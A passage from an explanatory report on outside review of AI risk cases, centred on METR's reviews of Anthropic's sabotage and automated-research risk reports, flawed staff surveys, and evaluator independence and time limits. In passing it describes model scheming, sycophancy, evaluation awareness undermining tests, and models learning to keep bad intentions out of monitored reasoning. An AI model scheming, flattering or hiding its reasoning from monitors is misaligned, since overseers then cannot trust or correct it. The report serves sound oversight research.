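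One example is the risk that a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model can do this partly because its training data contains relevant information, which the developer can't remove completely. The developer therefore trains the model using human feedback, then trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner has to decide whether to accept any remaining risk, including the risk that training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

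UK safety law usually requires a risk to be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues think this standard can help when even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the calculated risk infinite. But an AI company would be weighing its own costs against a danger to everyone else, so it shouldn't decide alone what is reasonable.

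Their approach would give safety cases more kinds of evidence, but the developer would still need to know whether test results carry over to new conditions. For example, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates were measured in tests, so a case that relies on them still needs a linking premise.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

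METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about its own models three times, with much more access than Barrett's team had. It examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and by Claude Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It then considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate dangerous research, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

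| Review | What METR had | Main disagreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | The model might reason about bad goals without writing this down | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 as both sides revised their documents |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment tests, and little evidence limited what the model could do | METR dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic's revisions |
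| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Internal review, survey questions, some internal monitoring results | The evidence did not establish the conclusion | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of a staff survey |

The October 2025 checklist contained assumptions that METR wanted Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, then revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication.

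One staff survey caused problems in both reviews of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. In March, METR understood that all five had changed their answers, and worried that contacting them might have pressured them. During the next review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

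The survey's design was a bigger problem. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so even 16 such answers can't support a claim that the risk is very low. They would be compatible with a 40% chance that the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option below 1% and surveying more people. It also recommended more neutral wording, because the form referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

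METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. In May, however, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was reassured by its own evaluations and by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. That absence is useful evidence about the model's ability because many users had tried to get the most out of it. But Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it released Opus 4.6, so it can't show that the release was justified at the time.

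METR labels each objection minor, significant or critical, depending on how much it affects the conclusion. Other reviewers would do well to copy this, because a decision-maker can't see from a long list of defeaters alone which ones matter. METR also reviewed the original and revised versions of both 2026 reports separately, as METR (2026) explains for the sabotage report, so readers can see which problems Anthropic fixed only after an outsider raised them.

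Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, although METR could tell the public that a review was under way. Anthropic didn't use the veto. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to removing confidential information.

### Outside review in late 2026

METR reports that it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence when preparing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier outside evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise, which METR tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026.

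Companies can still often decide whether a review happens. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. In September, executives of six companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

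Reviewers also often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its evaluation to fit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A review like the one of DeepMind's case would have to begin much earlier.

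Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could begin earlier. They could watch training and question staff to collect process evidence that tests of a finished model can't provide. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

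An evaluator that refuses payment may still not be fully independent. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to their models. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

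Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard and one of the reviewers of DeepMind's case, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. Banning every connection would therefore exclude many competent reviewers. The open letter proposes barring reviewers who have other large contracts with the company, which would exclude far fewer people and remove an obvious reason to be lenient.

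OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo gives outsiders more time. If Apollo's evaluators work full time throughout, they will do about six times as much work as Barrett's team did, with access to staff and internal records that the team lacked. But OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.
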